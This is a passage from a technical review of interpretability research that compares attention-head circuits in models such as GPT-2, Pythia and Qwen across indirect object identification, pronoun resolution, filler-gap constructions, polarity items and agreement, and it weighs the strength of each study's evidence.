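These results limit what the 78% figure supports. It comes from one model and two tasks that seemed to need a similar method. The claim that the tasks depend on the same components is weaker for GPT-2 Large and fails for the top ten heads in GPT-2 XL. The claim that different heads do similar jobs has some support there, but only for the copying step. The researchers did not test whether inhibition heads and mover heads are connected in the same way in the larger models.

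### Two heads are enough for a symbolic version

GPT-2's training on ordinary text might make its IOI circuit more complicated than the task requires. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small models only on a symbolic version of IOI. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a marker that prompts the answer. For "John Mary John", the answer is "Mary". There are only six names, and the models have no MLP blocks.

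A one-layer model with one attention head learned to give each of the two names in the input a probability of about a half. It attended almost equally to both names. A model with the same number of parameters split between two heads answered every input correctly.

The two heads do different jobs. The first attends to the two opening names and raises the scores of both. The second raises the score of the right name and lowers that of the wrong one. In simplified form:

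first head ≈ right name + wrong name

second head ≈ right name − wrong name

sum ≈ 2 × right name

The contributions for the wrong name roughly cancel. Adhikari notes that the separation is imperfect because the second head also writes somewhat along the sum of the two names.

On average, the second head attends to the repeated mention and to the opening name that does not recur. However, a one-layer model cannot detect the repeat and then pass the result to another head, as GPT-2 small does. The final marker's query is the same for every input, and each name's key depends only on that name and its position. The repeated mention therefore cannot change the ratio of the head's attention to the two opening names. It can only change how much attention is left for them, because the weights must sum to one. The network has to use this competition for attention to identify the right answer.

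Word position matters in the small model too. When Adhikari trained the same model without position information, its accuracy was only about 70%.

A model with two layers of one head each also solved the task, by passing information from the first head to the second. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%, compared with about 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. These results suggest that the second layer uses the first layer's output mainly through its queries and values, although the paper's abstract emphasises queries and keys. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads also influence the queries of its name movers, so the two-layer model resembles GPT-2 small more in this respect than the one-layer model does.

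The small models are good evidence that different mechanisms can produce the same IOI behaviour, but weaker evidence about why GPT-2's circuit is large. Adhikari suggests that training on many tasks at once makes circuits more complex. But GPT-2 small's circuit may also be larger because the model has to handle many more names, varied sentences and different distances between words. The small models were trained on all 60 possible inputs, so their perfect scores do not show whether they can handle anything new.

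### Newer evidence on IOI

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports that an apparently irrelevant word can affect GPT-2 small's performance on IOI. The study used 300 prompts in which people gave away one of eight things, such as a drink or a book. The model failed 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" (93.3%), but only 7.5% of the others. When the prompts were regenerated with five random seeds, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%.

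A feature associated with cryptographic keys was active on almost all these failures, but removing it did not improve accuracy on those prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the feature accompanies the failures but is not a sufficient cause of them at that layer.

The model's overall accuracy of 79.7% is not comparable with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported. The newer study counts an answer as correct only if the first word the model generates is the right name, while Wang and colleagues required only that the right name score higher than the other one. The model can therefore fail a prompt in the newer study even if the IOI circuit selects the right name over the other, because the model may generate a word that isn't a name.

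The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues shows that automated methods can find connections that reproduce IOI behaviour in the newer models Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Ranking connections does not by itself show whether these models detect the repeated name and inhibit attention to it, as GPT-2 small does. That would require the same tests of individual heads that were used to compare IOI with the colour task.

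## Pronoun resolution compared with indirect object identification

In GPT-2 Medium, many of the attention heads that help complete a sentence with a name in indirect object identification (IOI) also help complete one with a colour. Pronoun resolution is linguistically closer to IOI than the colour task is. In both pronoun resolution and IOI, a model has to find the people in the prompt, choose one of them and produce a word that depends on the choice, such as "her" after "When John saw Mary, he waved at".

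The last step is harder for pronouns. In IOI, the answer is already in the prompt, so a head that attends to "Mary" only has to copy the name. "Her" may not occur in the prompt, so the model has to derive it from the gender that the name "Mary" usually implies and from whether Mary is alone or part of a group.

Choosing the right name can also be harder in pronoun resolution. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available", neither name is repeated, so a reader can't rule one out on that basis and needs to know something about phone calls to see that "he" is George.

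A model can produce the right pronoun without identifying the right person. If everyone in the prompt is a woman, "she" is correct whichever woman the model identifies. A correct pronoun is therefore weaker evidence that the model has identified who the sentence is about than a correct name is.

### Heads for plural pronouns

Dang and colleagues studied how Qwen3-1.7B chooses between a singular and a plural pronoun. They used 300 prompts like "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" and 300 that replaced "her sister" with an object such as "her bike".

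They first measured how the wording affects the choice. For about 350 prompts, they subtracted the probability of the singular pronoun from that of the plural one and fitted a regression. When the two people differ in gender, its coefficients imply these differences:

| Second item | Mary **and** … | Mary **with** … |
|---|---|---|
| Another name ("David") | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| A relative ("her brother") | 0.13 | −0.46 |
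| An object ("her bike") | −0.53 | −0.63 |

When a sentence mentions two people, linking them by "and" favours the plural pronoun, while linking them by "with" favours the singular. When it mentions a person and a bicycle, the singular is more likely with either word. Dang and colleagues point out that people show similar preferences in psychological experiments.

To find the heads responsible, they patched in outputs from prompts that had either a bicycle instead of the sister or "with" instead of "and". Only one attention layer, layer 23 of 28, affected the output directly. Tracing back from that layer, they described three kinds of head.

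**Pronoun selection heads (23.12 and 23.13)** had the strongest effect on the answer. When "them" is likely, head 23.12 attends from the final "at" mostly to "Mary" and "sister". When the second item is a bicycle, the head attends to "Mary". Head 23.13 also attends to both people, and attends strongly from "and" to "Mary". The more these heads attended to the second item relative to the first, the more the model favoured the plural pronoun (correlations of 0.78 and 0.77).

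**The plurality formation head (17.9)** had the strongest effect on the value vectors that the selection heads read at the second item. From the token "at", it attends to all of "Mary and her sister", but only to "Mary and her" in "Mary and her bike". In "Mary with her sister", it attends to "Mary" and "with" and very little to "sister". This pattern matches the preferences in the model's answers.

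**The pronoun interpretation head (13.6)** attends from a pronoun to its antecedent, such as from "he" to "John" or "her" to "Mary". When the researchers added "them" to the end of the prompt, the head attended from that word to the whole phrase, especially to "sister" and "and". This head affects about 25% of the probability difference. Dang and colleagues suggest that it tracks which words refer to the same person and may not directly help predict the next pronoun.

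The evidence is strongest for the selection heads. The attention pattern of head 17.9 does not fit the path that the researchers measured. They found that the head acts through the value vector at "sister", but they describe its attention from "at". A head writes its output at the position it attends from, and this kind of model cannot send information back to an earlier word. The output of 17.9 at "at" could therefore reach the selection heads mainly through their queries, but patching those queries did not affect the prediction. The head must do something relevant at "sister" that its attention from "at" does not show.

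Attention patterns can also mislead. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues found that some heads attend to the words that should determine the pronoun but don't affect how well the model chooses it. The patching experiments show that the heads Dang and colleagues identified do affect the answer, so the doubt is about the roles assigned to them. Dang and colleagues also found that a late MLP block strongly affects the answer, but they don't know what it does.

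### The plural heads beside the IOI heads

Dang and colleagues report that the circuit generalises to Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 Medium. For GPT-2 Medium, they show selection heads and a plurality formation head, but no interpretation head. Merullo and colleagues had traced IOI in GPT-2 Medium, so the two circuits can be compared in that model.

Neither paper makes this comparison. The table below is an informal one that matches heads by role, because Dang and colleagues don't say whether any of their heads belong to the IOI circuit:

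| Step | IOI in GPT-2 Medium | Plural pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Link two mentions | duplicate-token heads and induction heads (such as 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9) match the repeated name | the interpretation head links "he" to "John" (shown only in Qwen3) |
| Choose | inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and another in layer 13) turn attention away from the giver | the plurality formation head attends to people who can form a group |
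| Produce the answer | movers (such as 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5) attend to the other name and copy it | selection heads attend to the antecedents, and the model outputs a pronoun |
| Lower a wrong answer | the negative mover (19.1) lowers the giver's name | none reported |

The circuits are most alike in the step that produces the answer. Some movers in GPT-2 Medium also help name a country's capital, so they could in principle make "her" more likely when they attend to "Mary". Wang and colleagues calculated which words the name movers would make more likely if they attended only to a given name. The same calculation could test the selection heads, but Dang and colleagues don't report one. The selection heads might therefore write the pronoun themselves or pass on information that the late MLP block turns into a pronoun.

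The circuits look less alike in how the model chooses between candidates. In IOI, the information that determines the choice reaches the movers through their queries, whereas in the plural task the selection heads' keys and values matter, but not their queries. The choice of prompts could explain much of this difference. Dang and colleagues patched the keys and values at the second item, which is the word that changes from "sister" to "bike". In IOI, the word that changes is the second mention of the giver. It comes after both candidates, so the information cannot reach the keys or values at those positions and must enter through the queries.

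Patching with the plural prompts also misses the step that most resembles IOI. In "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", the model has to avoid John as well as choose between "her" and "them". It has to avoid John in both versions of the prompt, so patching cancels out the effect of any heads that do this. The inhibition heads could therefore be active on these prompts without appearing in the plural circuit.

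A different pair of prompts would test this step. "When John saw Mary, he waved at" calls for "her", and "When John saw Mary, she waved at" calls for "him". Only one word changes, and it determines which person the model should avoid.

The method may also explain the lack of a negative mover. Dang and colleagues selected the heads that, when patched, caused the largest percentage drop in the plural pronoun's probability. Patching a head that normally lowers the right answer's probability would raise that probability, so this selection would miss it.

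### Copying a pronoun with its owner

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied a task in which the right pronoun is already in the prompt. In one example, the prompt introduces a technician with the pronoun "they" and then a customer with "she". The model has to complete "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair".

The researchers considered three ways in which a model might answer:

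- **Group binding:** it retrieves the pronoun that the prompt used for the technician, which gives "they".
- **Recency:** it repeats the latest pronoun, which gives "she".
- **Stereotype:** it uses the pronoun it associates with technicians, which gives "he".

Only group binding reliably gives the right answer. The sentence about the customer makes the task much harder for some models, lowering the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 83.2% to 51.2% and that of Qwen2.5-72B from 93.2% to 82.0%.

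Trinley and colleagues looked for these mechanisms in six models using a version of DAS that replaces a set of directions, called a subspace, and also learns how many directions to include. For each mechanism, they found a layer where replacing the subspace produced the predicted pronoun in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

They then tested each trained subspace, without further training, on three sets of prompts. In each set, two of the mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source prompt, which is meant to isolate the third. The success rates for Qwen2.5-7B were:

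| Subspace trained for | Prompts isolating recency | Prompts isolating binding | Prompts isolating stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group binding | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Stereotype | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Recency | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The binding and stereotype subspaces succeed and fail on the same prompts, while recency shows a different pattern. Trinley and colleagues conclude that binding and stereotype overlap and that recency is distinct. This makes sense because binding and stereotype both connect a pronoun to an occupation, the first using the prompt and the second using associations learned in training.

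The evidence that binding is a third, separate mechanism is weaker. In all six models, the binding subspace did not do best on the prompts meant to isolate binding.

The researchers also combined the three mechanisms in a weighted mixture and compared its predictions with the pronoun probabilities of ten models. Similarity ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. But this measure is lenient, since a mixture containing only the stereotype mechanism scored between 0.87 and 0.99. In OLMo-2 13B, leaving out binding improved the score from 0.953 to 0.975. For OLMo-2 1B, the stereotypical pronoun was "he" for nearly every occupation, so the stereotype mechanism is hard to distinguish from a general preference for "he".

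Finally, Trinley and colleagues looked for the attention heads that copy the pronoun. They distinguish between looking up the technician to retrieve that person's pronoun and repeating a recent pronoun regardless of whom it refers to. Both methods give the same word when the prompt mentions only one person, but not when a customer with another pronoun appears in between, because only the first method depends on whose pronoun it is.

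To find heads of each kind, the researchers reversed the order of the sentences about the technician and the customer and patched heads between the two versions. They then disabled those heads and tested the model on 50 more prompts.

In several models, retrieving the technician's pronoun depended mostly on a few attention heads. Disabling 11 heads in OLMo-2 7B reduced accuracy from 80% to 16%, while disabling 11 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling 29 heads reduced accuracy from 88% to 30%. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, disabling the selected heads reduced accuracy no more than disabling random ones.

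The heads that repeat a recent pronoun were usually harder to isolate. In OLMo-2 1B, lowering accuracy from 80% to 44% required disabling 72 of them, and disabling random heads also lowered it by 22 points. But in Qwen2.5-7B, disabling just one such head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. This suggests that the two ways of copying compete, and that a single head can change which one prevails in this model.

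The pronoun task resembles the colour task more than IOI, because the repeated word "technician" points to the answer rather than to a word to avoid. If GPT-2 Medium could do it, we might expect the model to use the content-gatherer heads from the colour circuit rather than the inhibition heads from IOI. Trinley and colleagues did not compare the heads they found with those used for IOI or the colour task.

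The pronoun prompts also differ from IOI prompts in that each one lists "he", "she" and "they" as options before the model answers. The heads that act at the final position might copy the answer from this list after earlier heads have selected it.

### World knowledge in Winograd sentences

Gender and number don't always settle who a pronoun refers to. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) studies Winograd sentences, which come in pairs where changing a word or short phrase changes the pronoun's referent. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul, but replacing "successful" with "available" makes "he" George.

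The researchers concentrated on the largest version of ALBERT, a masked language model from 2020 that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities of "Paul" and "George" in its place. The possible answers were therefore names, as in IOI, and the model never had to produce a pronoun.

They wrote 200 pairs of sentences, each in four versions:

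| Version | Example | What can settle the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful / available | knowledge about phone calls |
| Syntax | They tried to call George but ___ weren't / wasn't (last word hidden) | the number of the verb |
| Both | They tried to call George but ___ weren't successful / wasn't available | either |
| Synonyms | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't accessible / available | control, since the answer stays the same |

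ALBERT answered both sentences of a pair correctly in 31.5% of context pairs and 88.5% of syntax pairs. People did so in 94.1% of context pairs. To study successful performance, the researchers analysed only the pairs that the model got right in both versions, at most 63 of the 200.

The researchers swapped the model's internal vectors between the two sentences of each pair, one layer and position at a time. In the context version, the information about "successful" or "available" stayed mainly at that word in the early layers. It began to appear elsewhere in the middle layers, such as at the comma in one sentence, and was present at the two names from layer 9. In the syntax version, most of the effect was at the hidden pronoun from about layer 7, which suggests that information about grammatical number goes there directly from the verb. Swapping vectors between synonyms had no significant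 effect.

The researchers then swapped parts of individual heads. ALBERT has 64 heads and reuses their weights in every layer, so one head can act at several depths. Twenty-three heads had a significant effect. In the context version, heads 8 and 11 moved information from the deciding word to other parts of the sentence, and heads 45 and 53 brought it to the two names. In the final layer, head 60 attended from the hidden pronoun to one of the names.

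Number and world knowledge therefore seem to reach the pronoun along partly separate pathways. In one example that the researchers examined closely, however, both versions used head 8, though for different steps. The head carried information from the verb to the pronoun in the syntax version and helped collect information at the comma in the context version.

Yamakoshi and colleagues describe their findings about the differences between the pathways as highly exploratory. The model might also use simple word associations, as when "tasty" suggests a pie rather than a boat, although a further analysis made this seem unlikely. Because the researchers changed only one location in the model at a time, they could have missed attention heads whose function another part of the model can take over.

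Head 60 resembles a name mover because it attends from the answer position to the chosen name. But it relies on its keys at the two names, which already contain information from later in the sentence. This is possible in ALBERT because its attention runs in both directions. In GPT-2, the vectors for "Paul" and "George" cannot include information from "available", which comes later. GPT-2 would have to resolve the same pronoun another way, perhaps through the queries, as in IOI. ALBERT's pathway therefore cannot carry over unchanged to the models in which researchers have studied IOI head by head.

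### Little direct evidence

None of these three studies ran a pronoun task and IOI on the same model with the same method. Hanna and colleagues tested both tasks but compared whole circuits rather than the roles of individual heads.

GPT-2 small would be a natural place to compare heads, because the role of each head in its IOI circuit is known in detail. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* (2025) lists a 2023 study by Mathwin and colleagues among the circuit studies of GPT-2. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) used three methods to look for the components behind gender bias in GPT-2 small. Gender bias is related to pronoun resolution but distinct from it, because a component that makes "she" more likely whenever a nurse is mentioned contributes to bias without determining whether "she" refers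 to the nurse. Trinley and colleagues also cite later work in which circuits for bias were highly unstable.

GPT-2 Medium may be a better choice because it is the model in which Dang and colleagues found pronoun heads and Merullo and colleagues found the IOI heads. Disabling the IOI mover heads on pronoun prompts would show whether both tasks need them, but so many tasks use mover heads that the result would be weak evidence about a link between names and pronouns.

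A more specific test would be to make the inhibition heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John" or "he" in "When John saw Mary, he waved at". If the mover heads then attended less to "Mary" and "him" became more likely, the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads would work for pronouns as well as for names and colours.

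## Filler-gap dependencies and negative polarity items

The evidence on pronouns and indirect objects comes mostly from separate studies, which makes the circuits hard to compare. Researchers have tested different filler-gap constructions in the same models with the same methods, and have compared these constructions with negative polarity items such as "any", which depend on an earlier word in a different way.

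### Seven constructions with a gap

In a filler-gap sentence such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", at "liked" a model has to take into account that the object, "who", has already appeared, so the sentence can end.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied seven constructions with such a gap. They also counted how often each type occurs in 16,622 English sentences from the web:

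| Construction | Example up to the gap | Next word | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | was | 504 |
| Embedded question with "know" | I know who the man liked | full stop | 308, including "wonder" |
| Embedded question with "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | full stop | included above |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like | question mark | 82 |
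| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | full stop | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | was | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | full stop | 6 |

Many linguistic theories treat filler-gap constructions as one kind of dependency, although each has its own peculiarities. A model could learn a separate pattern for each construction, or a general rule that an earlier filler removes the need for an object.

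### What allows "any" and "ever"

"No student liked any of the films" is acceptable English, but "The student liked any of the films" is not. The word that makes "any" acceptable, here "no", is called its licensor. Kumon and Yanaka tested eight licensing contexts: "no", "if", "all", superlatives such as "fastest", direct questions, embedded questions with "whether", and two uses of "only".

An early theory held that all licensors create contexts in which a statement about a general category implies the same statement about a narrower one. "No student ate fruit" implies "No student ate apples", whereas "The student ate fruit" does not imply "The student ate apples". Questions also license "any" but do not fit this rule, so later theories distinguish several kinds of licensing. If the early theory described how a model processes licensing, one mechanism could handle every context. Kumon and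 Yanaka cite a 2021 study that found signs of such a mechanism in a small recurrent network, an older type of language model.

### Transferring a direction between constructions

Boguraev and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia 1.4B, an open model. They used DAS to learn a direction in the residual stream that carries the effect of the filler. Patching along this direction from "I know who the man liked" into "I know that the man liked" should make the model end the sentence instead of adding "him". They trained a separate direction for each layer and each position from the filler to the verb.

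They measured the effect with an odds score, which is the change in a logit difference:

odds score = (source answer − base answer, after patching) − (source answer − base answer, before patching)

Each answer stands for its logit. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 2 means it made the source's answer about seven times as likely relative to the base's. At each position, the researchers used the layer with the highest score.

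In the first experiment, they trained each direction on all the constructions but one and tested it on the one they had left out. They also varied animacy, meaning whether the filler was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). The coefficients of a regression that they fitted to the results imply these average scores:

| Tested on | Filler | "the" | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructions used in training, same animacy | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
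| Left-out construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Constructions used in training, other animacy | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Left-out construction, other animacy | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

When animacy matched, a direction applied to a new construction kept about half its effect at the filler and 94% at the verb. The model therefore seems to represent the constructions most differently where their words differ most, and similarly by the time it has to predict the next word.

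This transfer reflects more than a general preference for full stops over pronouns. One control task contrasted verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, as in "Yesterday that boy liked" and "Last night some man ran". It required the same choice between a pronoun and a full stop but had no filler. The other control was subject-verb agreement. At every position in these one-clause sentences, directions transferred significantly better to filler-gap constructions than to either control.

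At the verb, animacy mattered more than construction. A direction worked better on a new construction with the same animacy (10.8) than on a familiar construction with the other animacy (7.1). Standard accounts of filler-gap sentences give animacy no such role. Boguraev and colleagues compare the effect to the "lexical boost" in psychology, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily if its words are repeated. But changing "who" to "what" usually also changes the pronoun that the model has to avoid, from "him" to "it", which could explain some of the drop at the verb.

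Directions transferred less well to longer sentences. The researchers took directions from one-clause sentences and tested them on sentences like "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked up to "nurse", before anything in the sentence shows that a second clause will follow. Their effect dropped at "said", then gradually recovered, becoming clear again at "liked". The model may therefore carry the filler across the clause boundary differently.

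The main results were similar in Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B.

### Does frequency explain which constructions share?

In a second experiment, Boguraev and colleagues trained each direction on a single construction and tested it on all the others. This let them distinguish source constructions, whose directions work well on other constructions, from sink constructions, where directions trained on other constructions work well.

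Frequent constructions tended to be weaker sinks and, less clearly, stronger sources. Pseudo-clefts, which are rare, were a strong sink. The researchers suggest that a model develops robust mechanisms for constructions that are frequent, then reuses them for similar rare ones.

Two constructions do not fit the trend. Topicalization is as rare as the pseudo-cleft but was a surprisingly weak sink, and relative clauses are the most frequent construction but were a weak source. Boguraev and colleagues explain both exceptions by how similar the constructions are to one another. Pseudo-clefts look much like questions, while topicalization moves a whole phrase, such as "the boy", to the front. The relative clause is the only one of the seven constructions that is part of a noun phrase.

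A further regression supports the role of similarity. At every position, directions transferred better between constructions embedded under the same kind of phrase. At some positions, they also transferred better between constructions with the same type of filler, the same word order or the same reason for moving the filler to the front.

The evidence that frequency causes sharing is still thin. It covers only seven constructions, and the researchers used similarity to explain the exceptions after seeing them. The counts come from a small collection of web text rather than from Pythia's training data, and the two rarest constructions occur only six times each.

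### Three attention heads in Pythia 1B

Different heads can write to the same direction, so the DAS results do not show whether the constructions share components. Kumon and Yanaka therefore patched individual heads, attention layers and MLP blocks in the same seven constructions.

In Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers, heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 stood out at the final verb across the constructions. The patching results suggest three steps:

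1. In the early layers, MLP blocks at the filler encode its grammatical role.
2. In the middle layers, a few attention heads move this information to the verb. The effect of patching the residual stream at the verb rises sharply around layer 7.
3. In the later layers, MLP blocks at the verb turn the information into a prediction.

Kumon and Yanaka found the same pattern, with the same three heads, in 20 embedded questions taken from real text, so the result is less likely to depend on their artificial sentences.

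The evidence for sharing is that the patterns of scores are similar, with no overlap index or chance baseline, so it is hard to compare with the 78% overlap between IOI and the colour task. Other heads may carry some of the same information. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced four GPT-2 heads that normally attend from a verb to its subject to attend to another noun, and the model usually still favoured words that fit the real subject.

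### No single mechanism for polarity items

For polarity items, Kumon and Yanaka measured only how patching changed the probability of "any" or "ever". They left out alternatives such as "some" because whether "any" is allowed has little to do with how likely "some" is.

The important components varied with the licensor. With "no", information reached the last word of the prompt in earlier layers than with other licensors. Conditionals and superlatives differed in which attention layers and MLP blocks had the most effect at the last word. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the model has no unified mechanism for licensing. They suggest this is because licensing depends on the licensor's meaning as well as on syntax.

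This contrast with filler-gap sentences is informative because the researchers used the same models and much the same method for both. But the licensors, which include "if", "fastest" and "wonder whether", differ more in form than the fillers do, and some are much closer to "any" than others. These differences could explain part of the variation.

The result is also only about components. Kumon and Yanaka applied DAS only to the filler-gap constructions, so they did not test whether the licensors share a direction.

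### How the shared mechanism develops

Pythia's developers released copies of the models from different points in training. Kumon and Yanaka compared six of these checkpoints, from step 1,000 to the final step, 143,000.

The effects of patching the residual stream were close to their final values by step 4,000 for embedded questions, but were still below them at step 10,000 for pseudo-clefts. In both constructions, the effects of individual heads developed faster, and early layers developed before later ones. Both constructions ended up with the same mechanism.

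Kumon and Yanaka attribute the delay to frequency and report a similar trend in the other constructions. They say that embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts, but the counts by Boguraev and colleagues give a ratio of about 50 (308 to 6), and the ratio of 15 fits clefts instead. The pattern is a correlation, so to show that frequency is the cause, researchers would have to train models on text with more or fewer examples of one construction.

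*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) cites an experiment of this kind by Howitt and colleagues on recurrent networks, an older type of network. Adding examples of clefts or topicalization to the training data did not improve the networks' performance on other filler-gap constructions. The experiment tested only whether training on rare constructions helps with others, not whether training on frequent constructions helps with rare ones.

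Kumon and Yanaka also found the shared pattern in larger Pythia models (2.8B and 6.9B) and in another model family, Google's Gemma 3 (1B and 12B). Models with more layers processed the dependency in earlier layers. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B have the same number of layers but different vector lengths, and their patterns were similar, so the number of layers seems to matter more than vector length. In Gemma 3, relative clauses had higher scores than the other constructions.

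### Amplifying the three heads

If heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 carry information about fillers, strengthening their outputs should improve the model's performance on difficult filler-gap sentences. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied these outputs by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 in Pythia 1B and tested the model on BLiMP, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

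Factors above 1 improved accuracy on the filler-gap tests or left it unchanged where it was already near its maximum. Accuracy on most of the other patterns rose steadily with the factor, with one exception. The gains extended to sentences missing a subject or the object of a preposition, although the researchers had found the heads using only sentences missing the object of a verb.

Performance did not noticeably improve on polarity items, quantifiers or the rules for words such as "himself". Subject-verb agreement improved only where another noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". Kumon and Yanaka therefore suggest that the heads track grammatical structure over a distance more generally, rather than fillers and gaps alone.

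The gains are limited in range, so amplification is unlikely to help with everything. Amplifying other heads from the same layers would show whether the improvement is specific to these three.

The researchers tried the same approach on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B and amplified the heads it uses for filler-gap sentences. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 54.9%, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

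### What each method can miss

Kumon and Yanaka also ran DAS on Pythia 1B, again leaving out one construction during training. The learned directions did not generalise to the test set with new words and a different template. Activation patching gave much the same pattern on familiar and new sentences. The researchers conclude that the directions had probably overfitted, capturing features of the training sentences instead of the grammatical dependency.

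Activation patching has an advantage in this test because it involves no training. The new sentences changed both the vocabulary and the template, so the result does not show which change caused DAS to fail.

Later work suggests that answer words alone do not explain the problem. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) used answer words absent from training to test DAS directions for filler-gap sentences and verb agreement. Transfer within and across languages mostly remained above the controls. However, the test changed only the answer words, not the rest of the vocabulary.

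DAS can also misrepresent where the processing happens. When Kumon and Yanaka trained it on the combined output of an attention layer, it found weaker effects than patching did, especially in the early and middle layers. This would make the later layers look more important than they are. When they trained it on individual heads, the results were closer to those from patching.

Activation patching has a different weakness. It replaces a head's whole output, so it can show that head 7.5 matters in both clefts and questions without showing that the head writes the same information in each. In the DAS results for individual heads, a direction learned from the other constructions had an effect on the construction left out of training, which suggests that the heads carry similar information in each. But the effect was weaker on new vocabulary.

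A more direct test would be to copy the output of head 7.5 from a cleft into an embedded question without a filler, which would not require a learned direction. If the model then ended the sentence, the head's output would mean the same thing in both constructions.

Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, trained DAS on attention and MLP blocks in GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2-0.5B. They found strong effects in attention at certain points, followed by effects in the MLP blocks, and concluded that attention generally moves the information and MLP blocks process it. Kumon and Yanaka found the same with patching.

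Boguraev and Mahowald also studied sentences in which grammar restricts the gap. "I know what she looked down and saw" is acceptable, but "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. Linguists call a phrase that blocks a gap an island. The researchers trained directions on ordinary embedded questions and tested them on 33 verb pairs like these. The more strongly a model predicted a gap in a sentence, the better the directions worked. The models therefore seem to use the ordinary filler-gap mechanism in these sentences too, with something else blocking it to varying degrees. A separate blocking mechanism could also explain why amplifying the three heads in Pythia 1B did not noticeably improve performance on islands.

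### Models trained on child-scale data

Pythia was trained on far more words than any child hears. Desai and Nair tested whether a shared mechanism also develops in a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly the number an English-speaking child encounters by age 12. The model had the architecture of GPT-2 small, and its training text included speech by and to children, television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles.

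They compared main-clause questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalization, which is almost absent from it. At 19 checkpoints, they trained DAS on each construction and tested it on both. After 100 million tokens, the best odds scores were:

| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

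Directions transferred in both cases but worked better on the construction they came from. They also worked better when animacy matched, as in Pythia. A partly shared mechanism can therefore develop from this amount of text.

The model's sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies developed slowly. Scores were about 0.8 after one million tokens and about 3 after 10 million, and exceeded 8 only after roughly 50 million. Ten million tokens corresponds to the input of a child between two and five, but children show this sensitivity at about 18 months. Desai and Nair take this as evidence that people rely on language-specific learning biases that the model lacks. However, their model learned only from text, while children also learn from what they see and from interacting with other people.

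Training on topicalization and testing on questions gave higher scores than the reverse, which contradicts the idea that frequent constructions are better sources for transfer. Desai and Nair, who had predicted the opposite result, suggest that the model may develop a more specialised representation for questions because it sees so many of them.

It is unclear whether this asymmetry lasts through training, which made ten passes over the same text. The paper reports in one place that the two scores become similar in the later passes, and in another that the gap persists and grows slightly. So frequency may affect how early a model learns a construction without determining which constructions provide the shared mechanism.

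Part of the transfer may also come from the similar answers, since in both constructions the patch should make a punctuation mark more likely than an object. Desai and Nair acknowledge that punctuation could affect their results, but they did not include a task like the verb control in Pythia, which offered the same choice without a filler. Their evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore weaker than the evidence from the larger models.

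## Agreement within English and across languages

Amplifying the three filler-gap heads in Pythia 1B also improved subject-verb agreement when another noun came between the subject and the verb. Agreement is a good test of how widely a model reuses its components for grammar, because English has several kinds of agreement and many other languages have more.

Two words agree when the form of one has to match the other. Three kinds matter here:

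- **Subject and verb:** "The keys are here", not "The keys is here".
- **Determiner and noun:** "these books", not "this books".
- **Reflexive and antecedent:** "The girls saw themselves", not "The girls saw herself". Linguists also call this anaphor agreement.

Determiner-noun, subject-verb and reflexive agreement all require the model to detect whether an earlier word is singular or plural and choose the form of a later word to match, so one mechanism could serve all three. But a determiner is usually close to its noun, while a verb can come long after its subject. A reflexive can also depend on gender, as in "himself" and "herself", and the model has to identify its antecedent. These differences could require separate mechanisms.

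### Finding units that respond to grammatical errors

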